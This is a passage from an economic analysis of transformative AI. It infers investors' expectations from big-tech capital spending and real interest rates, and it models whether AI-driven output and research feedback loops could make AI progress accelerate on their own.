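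The calculation covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capex was $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and this spending only replaced it, the companies owned $620 billion of capital, written *K* below. After the boom they raise the stock from 0.75*K*, what remains after a year's wear, to *BK*. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Over four years they spend:

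total investment = (*BK* − 0.75*K*) + 0.75*BK* = *K* × (1.75*B* − 0.75)

The companies' capex for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives a *B* of about 2.7. Nearly half of that is Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, because no company had published guidance for that year. If 2027 spending only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, *B* would be 2.4.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for one more boom of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50 per cent probability. This gives three scenarios.

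| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added to US GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Averaged across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, AI adds about 26 per cent to GDP by 2030. But the investment data support only the moderate scenario, in which AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50 per cent chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom occurs.

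Wachter and Wachter derive their estimate of about 7 per cent yearly growth in the very long run from share prices. In May 2026 the dividends of large US companies were about 1 per cent of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter put investors' required return at about 8 per cent after inflation, so dividends would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to provide the rest. A boom with a 4 per cent chance each year gives the AI sector this growth on average, and the whole economy's growth approaches the same rate as AI becomes most of output. Many companies also return cash to shareholders by buying back shares, and counting buybacks would lower the estimate. If dividends and buybacks together came to 3 per cent of share prices, the same arithmetic would give growth of 5 per cent.

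The method shows what managers believe, and they may be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. Companies in a race may also each build for a market that only one can win. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor, and found booms between 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. The implied boom is still large, but much of the capital would be wasted and GDP would gain less. Managers could also be investing too little, out of caution or to protect a monopoly, in which case the true boom is larger.

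A more basic difficulty is separating what AI has already achieved from what investors expect it to achieve. Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending up to 2027 as a response to a boom that has already happened. If companies already saw a 50 per cent chance of another such boom within a year, a first boom of only about 1.9 would justify the same capital. AI investors clearly do look ahead, so 2.7 is probably too high an estimate of what AI has achieved so far, though it remains a fair summary of past and expected gains combined.

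Uncertainty about how much of the 2022 capex was for AI matters less than it seems. Suppose half of it went on warehouses and ordinary computing, and this spending stayed constant. *B* would then be 4.4, but it would apply to a sector half the size, so the effect on GDP would not change. Comparing the companies' worldwide capex with US GDP is a larger problem.

### Inferring expectations from interest rates

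*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, looks for the same expectations in the bond market. In an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors (*Basil Halperin*), Halperin explained that they use market prices because traders gain by being right, so prices combine what many people know. He knew of no good long-term prediction market on advanced AI. The best he had found was about whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus average people's predictions but don't make them risk money.

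People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. If investors thought transformative AI was near, long-term *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore be high whether they expected it to go well or badly. In the simplest version, without risk:

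real interest rate = *β* + *η* × growth of consumption per person

This equation also gives the return that GATE's planner requires. With the default values, consumption growth of 20 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 34 per cent. In May 2026 the US government could borrow for 30 years at 2.7 per cent above inflation, according to Wachter and Wachter. Investors were plainly not expecting growth that fast.

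The level of interest rates is harder to interpret when expectations are more moderate. With GATE's values, ordinary growth of 2 per cent implies a real rate of 7.9 per cent, far above the actual rate. Wachter and Wachter's model gives 3.1 to 3.9 per cent without an AI boom, which is also too high. A forecaster who subtracted either figure from the actual rate would get a negative number and conclude that investors expect AI to make them poorer. Changes in rates are better evidence than their level, provided the forecaster can rule out other causes, such as government borrowing or central bank policy.

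Interest rates also respond weakly to a small chance of an enormous change. A bond's fixed payment is worth little to people who have become vastly richer, and nothing after extinction, so buyers value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which neither happens. If such a change has probability *p* of happening during the bond's *T*-year life, that possibility can add at most −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yearly interest rate.

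| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Most it can add to a 10-year rate | Most it can add to a 30-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10 per cent chance of transformative AI could thus be hard to notice in 30-year interest rates. Bond prices also don't show whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

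Other effects can make investors' expectations even harder to see in interest rates. Wachter and Wachter find that uncertainty about AI makes people save as a precaution, which offsets most of the rise in rates that higher expected growth would cause. With their middle value for risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI makes up the whole economy, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, so lenders might accept slightly lower rates. If AI added 2 percentage points to yearly growth, US debt would fall from 120 to about 65 per cent of GDP over 30 years.

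Workers who fear their wages will fall have a reason to save more, which also pushes interest rates down. Cunningham summarises a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which output grows by 18 per cent a year while wages fall by about 85 per cent. The simple equation treats everyone as sharing in average growth, so it would predict high interest rates even if most savers expected their incomes to fall.

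### Whether the two methods agree

Both methods suggest that investors aren't at all confident that the future modelled in GATE will happen. If they were, they would be spending many times more on AI and demanding far higher interest rates. Similarly, Halperin says in the interview that his research points to a real but not high chance of radical change within a few years.

The moderate scenario also fits both kinds of evidence. A 5 per cent gain in GDP by 2030 would justify the capex, and in the simple equation with *η* equal to 1 it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to a 30-year interest rate. The evidence on Wachter and Wachter's larger scenarios is less clear. With the probabilities they assume, all three scenarios together would add about 0.7 percentage points to a 30-year rate, an effect that other influences could easily hide.

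The methods are not fully independent, because Wachter and Wachter use the 30-year interest rate when they work out long-run growth from share prices. The methods also reflect different people's decisions, since managers at five companies decide most of the capex, while interest rates depend on saving and borrowing across the whole market. High capex and low interest rates could therefore both accurately reflect expectations if those managers are more optimistic about AI than everyone else.

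Shorter-term bonds would better test the near-term scenarios. The same gains by 2030 would add about 2.1 points to a 10-year real rate if investors gave all three scenarios the assumed probabilities, but 0.5 points if they believed only the moderate one. A forecaster who assumes investors hold the more optimistic view should be able to explain why 10-year rates are not higher.

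## Testing whether AI raises output soon enough to pay for more AI

Output growth could become the main influence on when transformative AI arrives if the share of output spent on AI stops rising and AI makes the economy grow much faster. The extra output would then fund more spending on AI, even at a constant share.

Suppose the United States spends 10 per cent of its output on AI, above even the high ceiling of 7 per cent, and holds that share for five years. AI spending starts at $3.2 trillion a year, and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year.

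| Yearly output growth after inflation | AI spending after five years | Compute it buys, compared with the start | Share that would give the same spending with 3% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $3.7 trillion | 6 times | 10% |
| 10% | $5.2 trillion | 9 times | 14% |
| 30% | $12.0 trillion | 20 times | 32% |

After five years, growth of 30 per cent gives 3.2 times as much spending as growth of 3 per cent, but after one year it gives only 26 per cent more. The capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is growing faster still, by 77 per cent a year, and would multiply 17-fold in five years if it kept that pace.

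The timing of faster growth therefore matters as much as its size. In one case from the earlier section on arrival dates, spending growth slows to 5 per cent in 2030 and AI can perform all cognitive tasks by 2037. If output and AI spending grew by 30 per cent a year from 2030 instead, AI would reach that point about two and a half years sooner. If the faster growth began in 2033, AI would reach it less than a year and a half sooner. A late start is plausible, because in Davidson's 2023 model AI raises growth this much only after automating roughly half of all cognitive tasks.

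### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress gets faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. The condition uses eight elasticities.

| Symbol | If this rises by 1 per cent | The elasticity is the percentage change in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *f* | Efficiency of existing algorithms | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
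| *p* | AI capability | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| *e* | Compute for experiments | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| *k* | Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| *q* | Efficiency of algorithms | AI capability |
| *t* | Training compute | AI capability |
| *d* | Training data | AI capability |
| *y* | AI capability | Output |

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the loops add up. Progress accelerates by itself if:

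*pq*/(1 − *f*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *yq*(*e* + *k*)/(1 − *f*) > 1

The first term is the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves algorithms. Dividing by 1 − *f* accounts for the effect of past progress on further progress. In most industries *f* is well below one, because ideas get harder to find.

The other two terms are economic loops. In the second, better AI raises output, which pays for training compute and generates data, and both improve the next AI. This loop could work even if algorithms never improved. In the third, the extra output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

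If the sum is below one, progress slows unless people keep adding inputs, but the loops still amplify whatever they add. With a sum of 0.6, extra growth in the number of researchers eventually raises the growth of effective compute by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as much as it would without feedback.

A sum above one may later fall, because AI may quickly improve the algorithms that are easy to test and then make slower progress on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. Gains in narrow capabilities could speed up the core loop with little effect on GDP, and so without bringing in more money for chips.

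### How strong the core loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The loop exceeds one if:

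1 × (rise in research productivity per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which would give the core loop a strength of about 0.6.

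Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent per point. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, as Ho estimated, and research effort has grown threefold a year, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. If research effort has recently grown faster than that, the threshold rises again. So the data don't rule out a core loop that is already strong enough.

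*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds similar uncertainty with a different model, which keeps compute and the number of researchers fixed. In that model, progress accelerates only if AI both takes over research tasks quickly and does more work per unit of compute, with returns above one on each. The estimated returns are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) for work per unit of compute. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of simulations, and this share rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

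### Adding the economic loops

Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops because they want a simple calibration and expect these loops to work more slowly. Including the loops would also require five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how much GDP rises when AI improves.

Leaving them out could still matter a great deal. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that feedback could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production, which has the highest estimate, needs factories that take years to build.

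The numbers above give a rough estimate of how much AI would have to raise output. Suppose salaries take a third of research spending and compute for experiments and AI researchers takes the rest, ignoring data. The economic loops then have a strength of 6.5 × (1 + 2/3), or about 10.8, times the rise in output per index point. The core loop has a strength of 0.6, so the economic loops have to add 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Each point must therefore raise output by almost 4 per cent. According to Epoch AI (September 2026), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, AI would have to make output grow by about 70 per cent a year.

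That is impossible for today's GDP, but "output" in this model can also mean one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The table compares both measures of output and adds the four companies' capex, which measures spending directly.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Strength of the economic loops | Sum with a core loop of 0.6 |
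| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US output, if AI caused all its growth | 2% | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| The four companies' capex | 77% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| A developer's revenue | 200% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

(These sums assume that better AI caused all the growth in each row. If it caused only half of the growth in revenue, measured in logarithms, the last sum would be about 1.0.)

The table includes a capex row because the model assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. This in effect fixes the share of output spent on AI, so a model that measures output by GDP misses most of the recent growth in AI spending. Using a company's revenue instead captures some of that growth, because revenue that triples while GDP grows by 2 per cent becomes a larger share of the economy. But developers fund much of their research with investors' money, so even revenue doesn't fully measure what they can spend.

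A sum above one in the last two rows could not last, because it depends on money moving to AI from the rest of the economy. Once the share spent on AI stops rising, the first row applies, and AI has to raise GDP to pay for more AI.

If the share of output spent on AI is fixed at 10 per cent, a dollar of AI spending has to raise yearly output by $10 to pay for another dollar of AI spending a year. A developer that spends 80 cents of each dollar of revenue on AI needs only $1.25 of extra yearly revenue. A company can therefore seem to finance its own growth long before the economy could.

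### Linked sectors and explosive growth

One argument that AI could eventually raise GDP growth this much comes from history. World output grew by about 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900. Davidson explains in his 2021 report that higher output used to support more people, whose ideas raised output further. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when families began having fewer children as they got richer. AI systems that could do research and other work would restore it, because an economy can build more of them as it gets richer. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He also cites a survey in which economists expected average income growth of only 2.1 per cent a year.

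Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that help one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In an invented example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 per cent advance in either one speeds up its own further progress by 0.6 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. Either sector alone would slow down, since 0.6 is below one. But when both advance by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. Higher output strengthens the effect by paying for more research in both.

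Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, simulated growth heads towards infinity within six years. No real economy can grow without limit, so it is better to read the result as a forecast of very fast growth. The forecast also depends on fully automating software research, which has not happened yet.

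Automating production might matter even more than automating research. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives a formula for an economy in which robots make everything, including new robots:

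growth = share of output reinvested × robots that one robot could build in a year − fraction of robots that wear out

If the economy reinvests 10 per cent of its output and a quarter of the robots wear out each year, a robot must be able to build more than 2.5 others a year for the economy to grow at all, and 5.5 for it to grow by 30 per cent a year. Explosive growth can therefore happen with a fixed investment share, but only after machines replace people throughout production, including physical work.

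### Weak links

If tasks can't easily replace one another, the slow ones hold back growth, so output may depend on the tasks AI does badly. For example, a hospital with perfect automatic diagnosis still needs people to perform operations. Charles Jones emphasises these "weak links" in a 2026 working paper, according to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026).

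In a simple case, every product needs a fixed amount of each task, and AI does its tasks at no cost. All workers then move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, output can at most double. If it does 90 per cent, output can rise tenfold, and at 99 per cent it can rise a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks raises output far more than automating the first few.

By the same arithmetic, the fraction of tasks that only people can do has to shrink by 23 per cent a year for output to grow by 30 per cent a year. If that fraction started at half of all tasks, it would have to fall to 13 per cent in five years. If output grew by 3 per cent a year instead, the fraction would still be 43 per cent after five years.

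Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, but they find that growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast automation will advance, which theory alone can't settle.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason why automation might slow down. In their model, AI learns each task from data produced when the task is done. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks done by people falls ever more slowly. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. When the economy can also accumulate capital, they find that growth becomes explosive. Even so, slow automation late in the process makes it less likely that AI will pay for itself in time to affect an early arrival date.

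Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits GDP growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His median guess is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, or close to 30 per cent a year for the world. He is extremely uncertain about this, and his guess does not include a date for the peak.

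### What AI has added to output so far

Measured effects are far smaller than those in models of explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and co-authors (2026). Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

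If US output rose by 0.8 per cent and the share spent on AI stayed fixed, the four companies' $725 billion of capex would rise by only about $6 billion. The survey gives no sign that AI was already raising output enough to pay for more AI. It does not rule out a faster response later, since executives may not know what AI will be able to do in three years, and new companies may benefit more than existing ones.

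Most forecasts also imply a small effect on AI spending. Cunningham collects estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, including those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, and Korinek and Suh. The table applies these estimates to an economy that spends a fixed share of output on AI. Without the growth added by AI, output in this economy would grow by 5 per cent a year in current dollars, and compute would grow by a factor of 1.47 a year.

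| Forecast | Percentage points added to yearly growth | Extra AI spending after ten years | How far ahead compute would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% | 1 week |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | 1.4% | 2 weeks |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | 4–13% | 1–4 months |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 15% | 4 months |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | about 16 | 310% | 3.7 years |

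(Some of these forecasts are for productivity and others for output. The table treats them all as output.)

The first four assume that AI changes a limited part of the economy, as earlier technologies did. Acemoglu, for instance, expects companies to find it profitable to automate only 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh assume that AI will eventually do everything. A forecaster who expects full automation soon should therefore not use Acemoglu's growth rate. Nor should the forecaster assume that 18 per cent growth will pay for the AI that has to exist before that growth can begin.

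### Whether unmeasured output can pay for AI

The economists Korinek and McKelvey argue that GDP misses much of what AI produces, partly because many people use chatbots for free or would pay more than they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments by Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2026), who asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots and found that the benefit to users was substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenue.

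Surveys like this could in principle correct GDP for free products, but Trammell argues that real GDP has a deeper problem. Statisticians calculate its growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose an economy produces only food, which grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and their number grows by 1 per cent a year. Once people spend a fifth of their money on them, real GDP growth falls to 4.2 per cent, although people have as much food as before and music too. AI could likewise create so many new goods that real GDP growth stays ordinary even while technology advances rapidly.

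Unmeasured benefits mostly can't finance investment, because chip makers need to be paid in money. If 100 million people each get $500 of value a year from a free chatbot, they gain $50 billion a year, but the developer gets no revenue from them to spend on chips. If a tenth of them start paying $20 a month, the developer receives $2.4 billion a year. Investors may buy chips before users pay because they expect to charge them later, but they have to use existing savings or borrow.

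Free AI can also leave users with more money. Someone who stops paying a translator can save that money, which can then finance data centres, or spend it on a better AI system. But the translator loses the same amount of income, so the economy as a whole gains money to invest only if the translator finds other paid work.

Errors in real GDP matter less to a spending forecast than they may seem, because companies buy chips with current dollars. If AI improves a lawyer's advice but the fee stays the same, official statistics may understate real growth, yet the law firm has no more money to invest. A forecast that adds the unmeasured benefit to output before multiplying by the share of output spent on AI would therefore overstate AI spending.

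The main exception is work that AI does for the company that owns it. When a developer's AI finds a better algorithm, the developer can use it without selling anything. The benefit may not appear in GDP, but the developer can do more with its existing chips. This gain is already part of the core loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, so adding it to output as well would count it twice. If AI instead makes chips cheaper to produce, the gain belongs in price-performance, and a fixed AI budget buys more compute even if measured GDP growth does not change.
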